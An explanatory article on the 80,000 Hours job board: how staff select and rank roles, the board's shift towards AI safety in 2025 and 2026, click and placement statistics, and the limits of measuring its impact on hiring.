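# The 80,000 Hours job board and its role in hiring for AI safety

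## What is the job board, and how does it choose and rank roles?

The 80,000 Hours job board is a free website that lists jobs, fellowships, internships and courses for people who want their work to do a lot of good. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, runs the board. Its staff pick roles that employers have already advertised, publish a short summary of each and link to the original advertisement. Many of the roles are in AI safety and governance, which 80,000 Hours has focused on since 2025.

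Benjamin Todd and Will MacAskill started 80,000 Hours as a part-time project in 2011, when they were about to graduate from Oxford and could not find career advice that compared how much good different jobs do. The name refers to the number of hours in a working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. 80,000 Hours considers itself part of the AI safety community and the effective altruism community, whose members try to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. Its biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic foundation. 80,000 Hours takes no advertising money or corporate sponsorship, so employers cannot pay to be listed on the job board.

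The team behind the job board also runs advising and headhunting services. Advising offers free one-on-one video calls, but demand far exceeds supply. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls. Headhunting helps employers find candidates. De Santis explains in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that a hiring manager describes the person they need, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a staff member refines the resulting list. The job board is the easiest of the three to use because it requires no application and doesn't limit how many people can use it.

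The job board began in 2017 as a small experiment. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* describes a page of about 10 especially promising jobs, with over 70,000 views but no clear case of anyone changing jobs because of it. 80,000 Hours did not then intend to put more into it. But a redesign during 2018 increased the number of vacancies from about 20 to over 100, according to *List of 80,000 Hours content from the last 4 months*, and by December 80,000 Hours was counting 20,000 views a month and the first few hires.

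More than 180,000 people used the board in 2021. *Open position*, 80,000 Hours' advertisement for a head of the job board, reports that the board was by then the second most common way into the website, after the homepage. Many visitors therefore saw the list of jobs before reading any of the articles that explain its purpose. The number of vacancies grew from 1,820 in 2020 to 5,498 in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). Clicks through to vacancies rose from about 147,000 to 962,000 a year over the same period.

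### How a role gets onto the board

According to the 80,000 Hours job board's FAQ, a role must let someone contribute directly to solving a key global problem or build career capital, meaning the skills, experience, knowledge, connections and credentials that would help them work on such a problem later. Many roles do both.

80,000 Hours decides which problems count as "key" before it looks at any vacancy. It favours problems that the rest of society neglects, since a few extra people can achieve more there. It also gives great weight to future generations, which is much of the reason it worries about existential catastrophes, events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

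To find roles, staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations. They also hear of openings from experts, colleagues, and outsiders who fill in a form. In early 2022 the vacancies came from hundreds of sources, and a curator worked with an outsourced team to gather each week's batch. Much of that work has since been automated. Over the two years to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours more than halved the staff time spent on the board, which it attributes partly to automation.

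Staff then review the roles. If they know the employer and the type of role, they normally spend less than a minute on the details. They spend longer if the employer is unfamiliar or they are unsure of the role, and sometimes ask an outside expert or a colleague who knows the field. They post the roles that pass on the board.

If all 5,498 vacancies from 2024 had come from familiar employers, reviewing them at a minute each would have taken under 92 hours, not counting those staff turned down. Such a quick check can only work because staff have already formed a view of the employer and the type of role. Relying on that view is probably fine for the fifth research post at a small nonprofit when staff have read the first four. It is riskier at a company where the same job title covers quite different work across teams.

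80,000 Hours lists only roles that meet a standard it calls a "bar". In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), it admits that any bar will exclude some people's personal best option, but argues that having one gives users a clear view of what it thinks the best options are. The bar depends on the organisation's view of the world. In July 2026, for example, it stopped listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change because of the pace of AI progress. By listing a role, 80,000 Hours endorses the job but not the employer.

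The EA Opportunities Board, a rival job board, covers all the causes popular in effective altruism. In the discussion under its summer 2026 announcement, *The EA Opportunities Board now has full time roles*, 80,000 Hours recommended its own board to people who expect transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world drastically) in the coming years. It said other boards have more variety for people with no firm view on when that will happen.

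### What the board misses

80,000 Hours lists four kinds of role that it probably under-represents:

- roles in problem areas where its staff have less expertise
- roles at new organisations that they have not heard of yet
- roles at large organisations that advertise too many posts for anyone to pick out the best
- roles outside the United States and the United Kingdom, because staff find it harder to source and vet vacancies in other languages (the board does carry a fair number of remote jobs open to people anywhere)

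The board also omits jobs that nobody advertises. Brenton Mayer, who then worked at 80,000 Hours, listed these among its gaps in an older forum comment, along with early-stage organisations, roles that people design for themselves and graduate school. He noted elsewhere that the board had 161 AI policy roles at the time but none for a congressional staffer, although he considered that work part of the same career path.

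For experienced people, unadvertised jobs could be the board's biggest gap. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, estimated in *All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies* that more than 80% of senior hires in the effective altruism movement happen without a public posting. The figure is an impression, not a count, but Barnes deals with vacancies all day and has no obvious reason to play down what a job board can do.

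The FAQ therefore advises users to treat a listing as a positive signal about a role, but to draw no conclusion if a role isn't listed.

### What a user sees

Each role has a job card, a short entry with the job title, employer and tags. For some employers, the card also has a note with background or warnings. Staff use large language models to help condense the job description into bullet points. Someone deciding whether to apply still needs to read the original advertisement.

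One group of tags gives the experience that a role calls for: entry-level, junior (1–4 years), mid (5–9 years) or senior (10 years or more). Barnes used them to answer the claim that employers in biosecurity mostly want people with long experience. Of 287 biosecurity roles that the board posted in 2025, 113 had only entry-level or junior tags. A job-seeker in the field objected that many posts with a junior tag are also open to senior candidates, or ask for a master's degree or a doctorate. They may both be right, because the tags show who may apply, and in a crowded field that is a poor guide to who gets the job.

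In August 2026, visitors to the board's main page, 80,000 Hours' *Jobs*, could filter roles by salary, save or hide them, and sign up for daily email alerts about all new roles or those in a chosen category. They could also tick a box marked "Show only highlighted roles" to see only the ones that staff most want people to notice. 80,000 Hours introduced the highlighting in 2025 as part of its turn towards AI. The search tolerates typos, treats words in double quotation marks as an exact phrase and excludes roles containing any word that follows a minus sign.

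80,000 Hours also keeps an open copy of the list in Airtable, an online spreadsheet service, so that anyone can sort and filter it in ways the website does not offer. Some volunteers used it to build a version for software developers, after their search of the board for "engineering" returned 170 jobs, about three-quarters of them unrelated to software.

### The ranking formulas

A user can put the roles in four orders. "New" sorts them strictly by the day of publication, and staff ratings decide part of the order within a single day's batch. "Closing" puts the nearest deadline first. The other two, "Recent Ranked" and "Ranked", combine a role's age with the rating that staff gave it, using one formula with two different exponents:

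score = (rating + 1) / (working days since publication)^k × 1000

The value of k is 1.8 for "Recent Ranked" and 1.1 for "Ranked". 80,000 Hours adapted the formula from an old one used by Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers. Hacker News used readers' votes to rank links, but the job board uses ratings from staff, and clicks and applications don't affect the score.

Adding 1 to the rating gives even a role rated zero a score above zero, and multiplying by 1000 only makes the numbers easier to read. The exponent determines how quickly a role's score falls with age. When a role's age doubles, its score falls to less than a third under "Recent Ranked" (2^1.8 is about 3.5) and to a little under half under "Ranked" (2^1.1 is about 2.1). Weekends do not count towards a role's age.

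An example shows how much difference this makes. Its ratings are invented, because 80,000 Hours does not give its rating scale in the FAQ.

| | Rating | Working days since publication | "Recent Ranked" score (k = 1.8) | "Ranked" score (k = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role A | 9 | 5 | 552 | 1,703 |
| Role B | 1 | 2 | 574 | 933 |

Under "Recent Ranked", the mediocre but new role B ranks just above role A, while under "Ranked", A ranks well above B. A's numerator is five times larger (10 against 2), and the exponent k determines how much extra age that advantage can offset. A stays ahead until it is about 2.4 times as old as B under "Recent Ranked" (k = 1.8), or about 4.3 times as old under "Ranked" (k = 1.1), and in the example it is 2.5 times as old. Someone who checks the board every few days therefore misses little with "Recent Ranked", but someone who visits once a month would do better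 with "Ranked", where a strong role from two weeks ago may still be near the top.

During 2025, 80,000 Hours began testing sorting algorithms that weighed relevance as well as date. In the last quarter, it found that the existing algorithm performed best, according to its *Half-year update*. The one-sentence announcement doesn't describe the alternatives or define "best", and a test that counted clicks could well give a different result from one that counted good applications.

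### Impact or career capital?

The board uses two listing criteria but puts all the jobs in a single list. Users may therefore assume that 80,000 Hours thinks a job itself does a lot of good, when staff may have listed it mainly for what they would learn there.

Some time before September 2023, a critic in the effective altruism community ran a Twitter poll whose question stated that the board mixed impactful jobs with jobs meant to build career capital, and that there was no way to tell which was which. Of 140 votes, 55% went to the answer that the voter had not known this and thought it important. The other answers got about 15% each. The voters selected themselves and the question presented the complaint as a fact, so the percentage is a poor guide to what the board's users in general believed. Still, some 77 people close enough to effective altruism to come across the poll had misunderstood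 what the board was.

The critic was thinking of an experienced engineer who already has plenty of career capital, wants to move to something useful, and picks an employer without knowing that 80,000 Hours listed it for the training.

The board's managers at the time replied that they could not sensibly score every role for impact and career capital separately. They argued that the most impactful roles are also very good for career capital, and that a great person can have a lot of impact even in a job that is mostly training. One commenter gave the example of a junior government post writing documents that no one important reads, which does little good at first but may lead to a lot once the person is promoted. Others were unconvinced, arguing that whoever adds a role to the board must have a reason and could state it.

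80,000 Hours eventually created a "Career development" category, with a tag on the job cards and a filter that removes those roles. In September 2023 the critic said the complaint was mostly resolved. In August 2026 the same critic looked at the board again and called it misleading, because the explanation of the category was in a small submenu. 80,000 Hours replied that every card in the category has the tag and that many people use the menu that contains the explanation.

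A bigger issue than the tag's visibility may be that ticking "Exclude career development" does not necessarily remove entry-level and junior roles within the problem areas, though 80,000 Hours says in its FAQ that career capital is a primary benefit of those too. The July 2026 policy added to the confusion. 80,000 Hours still lists junior roles in global health and animal welfare, but now values them chiefly for the skills people could later bring to work on AI, which is not how the charities offering them see it. It promised to make this clearer on the board, but until the cards do so, the filter separates the two criteria only roughly.

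### The user portal and the AI advisor

To supplement its job list, 80,000 Hours launched a test version of a user portal in late 2025. The portal recommends jobs to each user, helps them track their applications, and includes a chatbot called AdvisorBot. The team missed its target for clicks on the job board that quarter because it had prioritized the portal.

The chatbot has since become the AI advisor, which Addison, De Leo and colleagues presented in September 2026 in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable model and can search the whole board, including obscure roles that a user would be unlikely to scroll down to. It stores what users tell it about their skills and plans so that it can email them later about a suitable opening or a deadline. Users can also upload a CV to get suggestions that fit it. Unlike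 the calls with human advisers, it requires no application (80,000 Hours, *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*).

The advisor relies on what Claude already learned from the internet, with instructions to search when details or recent facts matter. The team did not train its own model or connect the chatbot to a library of 80,000 Hours articles. It spent most of its effort writing guidance for the model and testing its honesty. In one test, the developers present the advisor with users who correctly suspect that a job is too much of a stretch for them, and check that it does not respond with empty encouragement. This is a sensible test for a job tool, since flattery would lead people to apply for jobs they won't get.

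Users gave the advisor an average of 6.0 out of 7 across 911 responses. The question appears only after the advisor's fourth message, so the average excludes anyone who gave up before then. Human advisors averaged 6.03 for the usefulness of their calls in 2024, but the two scores are hardly comparable because the people, questions and stakes were all different. Addison and colleagues call the product experimental, have seen it write poorly calibrated answers, and recommend that users discuss its conclusions with a friend or mentor.

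They also discuss whether the advisor pushes people towards AI safety. In Addison's experience, it helps users find animal welfare jobs if they ask for them, but brings up AI safety if they ask which cause to prioritise. Either way, it draws on the jobs that staff have already selected for the board. Users can let the advisor pass the information it collects about them to the headhunting database, and 80,000 Hours may then put them forward for jobs that never appear on the board.

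## How much of the board is about AI, and how did that change?

By 2024, AI was the largest subject on the job board, with roughly a quarter of the roles. 80,000 Hours has since moved further towards AI than that share suggests, in where its staff look for roles, which employers it features and, from July 2026, which jobs it refuses to post. Clicks are a separate measure because they depend on users as well as on which roles staff show them.

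### The share of listings

On 27 June 2024 the board had 897 live roles, of which 264 were in AI safety and policy. Global health, climate change and animal welfare, which 80,000 Hours has since cut back, had more roles combined, at 317.

| Problem area | Live roles, 27 June 2024 | Share of all roles | What 80,000 Hours did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 264 | 29% | More prominence from 2025 |
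| Global health and development | 202 | 23% | Less searching from 2025, no mid-career or senior roles from July 2026 |
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | 90 | 10% | Kept |
| Climate change | 61 | 7% | Same as global health |
| Animal welfare | 54 | 6% | Same as global health |
| Nuclear security | 25 | 3% | Kept |
| Global priorities research (now "macrostrategy") | 24 | 3% | Kept |
| Building effective altruism | 22 | 2% | Kept |

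Most of the remaining roles were in the "Career development" category. Some roles have more than one tag, so the rows overlap a little.

Unlike a count of live roles, a count of new postings does not depend on how long each advertisement stays up. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports an average of 63 new AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, with a record in January 2025. The board posted 5,210 vacancies in total in 2023 and 5,498 in 2024, so AI's share rose from about 15% to about 23%. Non-AI postings fell by roughly 200. The board was therefore shifting towards AI before 80,000 Hours announced any change of strategy.

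AI roles on the board grew by 67% while the board's total grew by only 6%, probably because employers were advertising more AI jobs. 80,000 Hours cautions that it has also become better at finding jobs over the years. This may account for some of the trend, but not much unless the improvement was mostly in AI, because finding more jobs in every field would have raised the total by more.

A later count from outside the organisation, Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), used data from Barnes on every AI safety and security role posted between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. Subtracting the roles implied by the earlier monthly averages from the total of 3,654 leaves roughly 120 a month from January 2025 onwards, only about 15% more than in 2024. This rough estimate assumes that both counts used the same tags. If it is about right, most of the growth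 in AI listings came before the 2025 strategy, and AI roles were still a minority of new postings a year after it.

The label "AI role" also covers a broad range of work. Staff had tagged 43% of the postings in Zurek's data for research skills, 24% for policy, 21% for software engineering and 19% for information security, with some roles in several groups. The postings came from 540 employers, most of which Zurek had never heard of.

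The 80,000 Hours job board had 909 live roles on 31 August 2026, almost the same number as in June 2024. If AI's share has grown since then, the board probably has fewer roles in other subjects.

80,000 Hours warns in the board's FAQ that the number of roles in an area fluctuates and is not a sign of the area's importance. It has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, yet in 2024 more than two-thirds of the live roles were about something else. The counts depend heavily on who is hiring. A large health charity may advertise more than a dozen posts at once, while a research group of ten people may advertise one a year.

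### The change of strategy in 2025

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (80,000 Hours and Niel Bowerman, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). Bowerman, the chief executive, said in the comments that staff mainly use Google DeepMind's definition of AGI as a system that performs at least as well as half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The organisation argued that AGI by 2030 was plausible, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence the outcome before governments and companies settled on laws and norms.

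The change affected the job board less than the rest of the organisation. 80,000 Hours would produce almost no new articles on topics unrelated to AI, because they took time away from articles about AI. Adding jobs in other fields takes little away from finding jobs in AI, so the board would keep listing them, but 80,000 Hours and Bowerman would raise the board's bar for including them.

Barnes said that the higher bar would mostly affect global health, animal welfare and climate change, where he would spend less time finding new employers and weighing up borderline roles. For these areas, 80,000 Hours planned to rely more on outside evaluators and accepted that it might miss less established organisations. An excellent job at a little-known malaria charity could now be absent because nobody at 80,000 Hours had looked at it, rather than because it had failed to meet a stricter standard. Barnes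 interpreted the new focus broadly enough to leave biosecurity, nuclear security and effective altruism work unaffected, since he thought they all mattered if AGI might come soon.

The change is clearest in the board's list of featured employers. 80,000 Hours used to highlight the top organisations in each problem area, but in 2025 it switched to those with promising opportunities for making AGI go well. It now features 54 employers and collections of roles, 47 of them tagged for AI safety and policy. The other seven include biosecurity groups, effective altruism organisations and Concordia AI, which works on AI in China but has a different tag. None has a tag for global health, animal welfare or climate change. In June 2024, four of the eight employers at the top of the board's organisation filter were global health charities: GiveDirectly, Malaria Consortium, One Acre Fund and Evidence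 Action.

The featured list measures only prominence. Several of the 54 organizations on it have no open roles, while Anthropic has 39 and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have 28 each.

Many readers of the announcement were unhappy, including some who work on AI. They mainly complained that 80,000 Hours had spent over a decade building a trusted service for people with many different concerns, and that smaller groups could not replace it quickly. Several would have preferred a separate organisation for AI careers. Staff replied that they had considered a second website, but that the existing one did not reflect how urgent they thought the problem was. An organiser of a student group in Chicago expected to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for career advice. Another commenter thought it much better for an organisation with strong views to be open about them than to appear neutral.

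In that discussion, a student organiser advised groups to recommend the job board mainly to people interested in AI, and to mid-career and senior people in other fields. That advice is now partly out of date, because sixteen months later 80,000 Hours stopped serving many of the mid-career and senior people in other fields.

### The July 2026 decision

Barnes decided that 80,000 Hours would stop posting mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. He wrote that AI models released over the previous months, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos, had improved faster than he expected, and that this had changed his view of where experienced people could do the most good.

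He thinks transformative AI could quite plausibly arrive within five years and will quite likely arrive by 2040. He doubts that things will go well by default with so little time to prepare, and he considers AI safety, biosecurity and macrostrategy (research on humanity's long-term priorities) very neglected. He also thinks AI capabilities are very unlikely to plateau. If they did, the world would change little and other work would regain its relative importance. If that scenario can be set aside, he thinks even someone who cares only about human health or animals should want, above all else, the arrival of transformative AI to go well.

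The organisation's own forecast had moved slightly the other way. Until early 2026, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* referred to AGI by 2030. It now says "within the next decade", because 80,000 Hours considers 2030 to 2035 more likely than anything earlier, though it gives neither period a probability above half. This is compatible with Barnes's position, because he had become more confident that transformative AI will come in the next 15 years or so. The decision therefore depends less on a very early date than the phrase "all-hands-on-deck", which he uses twice, might suggest.

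Unlike the 2025 change, which was about how staff spent their time, this one was about what they were willing to recommend. Posting the roles still took little effort, and Barnes acknowledged that 80,000 Hours could have continued out of habit, to keep its audience, or from a sense of obligation to the effective altruism community, but he preferred to act on what he believed.

One of several objections Barnes answered in the post is that work outside AI is much more tractable, meaning extra effort produces results more reliably. A charity that distributes bed nets can estimate how many lives it saves, whereas an AI safety researcher may never know whether a project helped. Barnes accepted the point but thought the urgency and importance of AI outweighed it. He gave no figures for either side, so a reader with a different impression of AI safety's track record has little reason to be persuaded.

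Another objection is that some people's best opportunities lie outside AI because of who they are and what they know. Barnes replied that fit usually depends on the type of role, not the cause, since every field needs operations, strategy and communications. Zurek's data partly supports this. Of 349 leadership roles in AI safety and security, 52% were tagged for management, 36% for operations and only 9% for research. Zurek notes that the tags record only the main skills, so some of these jobs may also require technical knowledge.

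The reply is weaker for specialists, because an epidemiologist or an expert in poultry welfare can't move to AI as easily as a finance director can. People tend to specialise more as their careers go on, so the policy applies to the people who find it hardest to change field. Barnes has said elsewhere that applicants with great credentials often fail because roles require a particular skill set and a lot of background knowledge of AI safety or effective altruism, and that organisations can find it very difficult to absorb more staff. Both points suggest that an experienced person who takes his advice may spend a long time looking.

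Another worry was that the board would lose part of its audience, including people who might have become interested in AI later. Barnes expected the audience for AI roles to grow with public interest in AI, and said that even a fall in engagement would not be a good enough reason to post jobs he found less promising.

Entry-level and junior roles in the three areas stayed on the board because of the career capital they offer. Barnes singled out charities connected to effective altruism, which train people to estimate probabilities carefully and compare options by expected value. He thinks both habits are very useful in AI work. 80,000 Hours also planned to loosen its criteria slightly for early-career roles, to make up for some of the senior ones it removed. Barnes said the number of roles outside AI had not dropped dramatically as a result. The decision could therefore have a large effect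 on a charity looking for a director while barely changing the total number of listings.

### What the clicks show

To support the claim that the audience was already focused on AI, 80,000 Hours reported that about 88% of the board's users since the 2025 change had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, 4% on a balance of the two, and 8% only or mostly on other roles. These are shares of users, not clicks, so someone who opened one advertisement counts as much as someone who opened fifty.

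The figure depends on what counts as relevant, so the preference for AI may be less overwhelming than it seems. Barnes uses "non-TAI" (not relevant to transformative AI) as shorthand for global health, animal welfare and climate change, so the relevant roles probably include everything else on the board, such as nuclear security and general policy jobs. By that definition, about 65% of the live roles in June 2024 were already relevant.

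Users with no preference would click on roles at random. If each clicked on five roles and 65% of the board was relevant to transformative AI, about 76% of users would click mostly on relevant roles. If 75% of the board was relevant, about 90% would, which is slightly above what 80,000 Hours observed. Real users do not click at random, but the example shows that the mix of roles alone can lead a large majority of users to click mostly on AI-relevant roles.

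Staff had added to the effect by starting to highlight some AI roles and searching less for roles in other areas. Some people who wanted jobs in global health had presumably also stopped visiting after the 2025 announcement. The split is therefore decent evidence that the July decision would inconvenience only a minority of the remaining users, but not a reliable guide to what people would have chosen from the more even board of 2024.

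### How other boards divide the work

Barnes acknowledged in July that 80,000 Hours could be wrong, and put links to other boards in a more prominent place on its own. He recommends three:

- Probably Good, a career advice organisation, has the widest range of roles across causes. It highlights about 20% of them as those in whose impact it has more confidence.
- Animal Advocacy Careers specialises in animal welfare.
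- The EA Opportunities Board, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, concentrates on organisations connected to effective altruism.

The EA Opportunities Board used to list mainly internships, volunteering and part-time work. It began adding full-time roles in April 2026, partly because 80,000 Hours no longer covered all causes equally. According to *The EA Opportunities Board now has full time roles*, monthly visitors grew from about 1,500 at the start of 2025 to about 7,900 in July 2026, and 48% of visitors did not use the other popular boards for such jobs.

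But the EA Opportunities Board is only partly an alternative, because it imports most of 80,000 Hours' full-time roles and most of Probably Good's highlighted ones, according to *The EA Opportunities Board now has full time roles*. When 80,000 Hours drops a senior job in global health, the EA Opportunities Board has to get it from Probably Good or the employer. Barnes said he had been coordinating with the other boards so they could keep supporting the affected organisations. Climate change is the least covered of the three areas. Barnes recommended no specialist board for it, although 80,000 Hours mentions Climatebase, a site for climate technology jobs, in its FAQ.

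Job-seekers in AI safety now have fewer job lists to choose from. *Working on AI Safety*, a page from the course provider AI Safety Fundamentals, says the provider no longer maintains its own job board and recommends the 80,000 Hours board, which has a wider range of roles. AI Safety Fundamentals still sends a selection of opportunities to its newsletter subscribers, but its students now depend on what Barnes and his colleagues post for a full list.

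## How many people does the board place, and where?

80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found an opportunity on the job board and got it in 2024. It thinks the true number may be up to three times as high. The count of 142 covers every subject on the board, from AI to climate change, and includes volunteer projects and grants as well as paid jobs.

### Clicks and known placements

| Year | Vacancies published | Clicks through to vacancies | Clicks per vacancy |
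|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

Vacancies tripled between 2020 and 2024 while clicks grew more than sixfold, so clicks per vacancy roughly doubled. A click only means that someone opened the employer's advertisement, and one person may open many advertisements without applying for any of the jobs.

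In 2024, 80,000 Hours knew of one placement for roughly every 6,800 clicks. It expects the real number of placements was at most three times the number it knew of, which would be about one per 2,300 clicks. The true ratio is probably between the two.

80,000 Hours attributes the undercount to delay and to the limits of its reporting. The delay affects its figures for 2025. When it published its review partway through the year, it knew of only 40 placements for 2025, well behind the pace of 2024. Placements may have slowed somewhat, but hiring takes months, and news of it takes longer to reach the board's staff.

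Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that runs a job board for another cause, also had trouble counting hires. Its *Program 1 achievements* (2022) reported about 14,000 clicks between August 2021 and April 2022, and eight people who had found their roles through the board from 2021 to mid-2022. That is about one known hire per 1,750 clicks, but the two periods don't match and eight people are too few to compare the two boards. The charity suspected that it was missing hires, because it is hard to get feedback from people who use a job board.

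### The survey of employers

Around the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about how useful the board was for finding candidates. It learned of around 181 placements it had not known about, according to its update for the second half of the year. Some of these people may have started work in 2024 or earlier, so 181 is not a total for 2025 and does not show that placements rose from 142.

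The survey also asked about quality, and among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 20.8% of top candidates. That is an impressive share for a free service that requires no work from employers. But the figure leaves out 46 organisations, which may well differ from the rest. An employer that had never hired anyone through the board would have little reason to work out a percentage. If the figure is a simple average across organisations, and the other 46 had no top candidates from the board, the average for all 91 would be about 10%. Including the missing employers could also raise the figure, for example if a large company gets many good people from the board but doesn't record where they came from.

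Even the employers who answered may not remember, or may never have known, where the people they hired saw the job advertised. Someone might see a role on the board, hear about it again from a friend and then apply on the employer's website. The employer could credit that hire to the board, the friend or neither, depending on what it remembers or what the application form asks. Employers may also give the board too much credit when the organisation asking is the one that sends them free applicants.

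Their median satisfaction with the board as a source of applications was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, even though the board was sending them more weak candidates than before. Weak applications take up staff time, which is a problem for a small organisation. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article based on 25 interviews with career changers, employers and recruiters, mentions one organisation that received 670 applications for a single post, and puts the time employers spend on each candidate at 30 seconds to five minutes. At those speeds, a first look through 670 applications takes between 6 and 56 hours.

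### Where people went

80,000 Hours has published two breakdowns of its known placements by organisation, one for 2018 to 2024 and one for 2018 to 2025. Both are images, and the surrounding text doesn't include figures for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research (a nonprofit that does technical AI safety research), GovAI (an AI governance research centre) or the UK AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced models).

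The number of vacancies on the board doesn't measure how many people it places. A company can advertise dozens of roles there and fill them all with people who heard about them elsewhere or who already work at the company. Internal hiring is a serious possibility at frontier AI companies. In late 2025, MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that AI companies rely heavily on their existing engineers for jobs that involve building safety measures into products. Outsiders have a better chance at safety research roles, especially if they specialize in an area such as testing language models.

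The 2018–2025 breakdown groups fellowships, contract work, volunteering and scholarships as "other placements". 80,000 Hours describes two of these fellowships as especially exciting, MATS and the Horizon Fellowship, which places people with technical expertise in US policy jobs. It doesn't give the number of placements for either in the text.

One person's account shows how hard it can be to say what led to a hire. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, Jim (2025) describes a job search that began when he was 57 and took him from urban planning to operations director of MATS. The 80,000 Hours board was always his main source of job postings. Between January 2024 and April 2025 he looked at nearly 200 opportunities and applied for 51 jobs. He also went to four effective altruism conferences, spoke with well over a hundred people, joined a programme for people starting AI safety organisations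 and did contract work for groups he met during the search. Two of his references came from the programme and one from the contract work, and the heads of MATS knew or had heard of the groups on his CV. By his fourth conference, people were telling him about jobs before they were posted.

Jim doesn't say where he first saw the MATS vacancy. If he saw it on the board, a count of placements would credit the board with a job that also depended on two years of meeting people. If a friend sent it to him, the count would leave out the many evenings he spent on the board learning which organisations existed and what they wanted.

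### Is "pipeline" the right word?

People who work on AI safety often talk about "talent pipelines", meaning programmes that turn newcomers into employees. MATS, for example, selects people, trains them for months and lets potential employers watch them work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the evidence on hiring compiled in spring 2026, cites MATS's own figure that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in the field. The review warns that MATS is unusually prestigious and that other fellowships may do worse.

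80,000 Hours selects the jobs on its board but doesn't screen applicants. Most visitors can find a role and apply for it without 80,000 Hours ever learning their names. This allows the board to serve many people, but it also means 80,000 Hours knows little about what happens to them afterward.

The board can still help AI companies hire indirectly, because it lists fellowships that can lead to jobs there. Someone who finds MATS on the board one year and joins Anthropic the next would count as a fellowship placement, not an Anthropic one. The board could therefore contribute more to hiring at AI companies than any breakdown by employer suggests. How much more depends on whether the fellowships needed the extra applicants. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some receive thousands of applications per intake.

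### What would have happened without the board

The difference a placement makes depends on whether the person would have applied without the board, and whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

Some people surely would have applied anyway, since they could have found the same role on another board or the employer's website. Anyone who wants to work at Anthropic, for example, can look at its careers page. The board probably matters more for the many obscure employers in Zurek's data.

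80,000 Hours has measured this for its services as a whole, but not for the board alone. In its 2022 user survey, discussed in reader comments on 80,000 Hours (2023), 1,021 respondents said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Of these, 266 had taken a different job or course of study and had at least a 30% chance of not doing so without 80,000 Hours. Staff judged 19 of those cases to be the most impressive and another 69 to be moderately impressive. The standard is lenient, because someone who would probably have made the same change anyway can still meet it, but about three-quarters of the 1,021 did not. Those who met it most often named the website as the most important factor.

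Brenton Mayer, who ran impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours until late 2022, explained in the same discussion why he had never found a single number he trusted. The best candidate, a measure built largely on detailed case studies, lagged years behind events and took hundreds of hours to compile. Different staff gave the same case different scores, and so did the same person at different times. People may also have given flattering answers because 80,000 Hours staff asked the questions. Mayer offered the list of known job board placements, which he called "concrete and incomplete".

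Animal Advocacy Careers interviews each person it places and adjusts its count for the importance of the job and for what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours could do the same with a random sample of its placements. Thirty candid interviews would be better evidence of the board's effect than more click data.

It is harder to find out whether the employer would otherwise have found someone equally good, because the person who got the job can't know. The employer might be able to tell if it compared the new hire with the runner-up while it still remembered both.

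### How headhunting counts its hires

80,000 Hours' headhunting service uses a stricter standard, counting only placements in which its search made some difference to who got the job. From 2023 to mid-2025 it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 such placements, or about one for every 20 searches. The true rate is probably higher, because 264 of the searches date from 2025 and many of those could not yet have led to a hire.

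For 15 of its cases, 80,000 Hours says it required that the employer was not otherwise considering the person and that the person had not applied by any other route. This is good evidence that the person would not have got the job without the search. 80,000 Hours also says the roles would probably have stayed empty, but these criteria don't establish that, because the employer may have had a good second choice.

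The board's 142 placements in one year and headhunting's 24 in two and a half years don't measure the same thing. Nobody has checked how many of the 142 would have applied anyway. If, hypothetically, four in five would have, the board would be left with about 28 for the year, before any correction for the cases it missed, and the gap between the two services would be much smaller.

De Santis reports that headhunting helped to place more than 40 people between the start of 2025 and August 2026, but does not say whether all of them met the stricter test. In the latest quarter the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations. About half of the people hired for the jobs it searched for had never been in its database.

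### Jobs that employers never advertise

Barnes estimates that employers make more than 80% of senior hires without a public advertisement, but only something like 20% of junior hires. Barnes was replying to a forum author who guessed that 30–50% of all paid roles in the effective altruism movement bypass open hiring. The two estimates are consistent if senior people make up between a sixth and a half of hires. Both are about the movement, so they may not hold for governments or large AI companies.

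The MATS interviews suggest why employers hire this way. Organisations have few senior researchers to supervise new staff and can't risk a hiring mistake, so they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a reference from a colleague they trust, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. MATS has an interest in this finding because it runs a fellowship that provides this kind of evidence, and it describes the study as a synthesis of impressions. But the reasoning is plausible, and it matches what happened to Jim.

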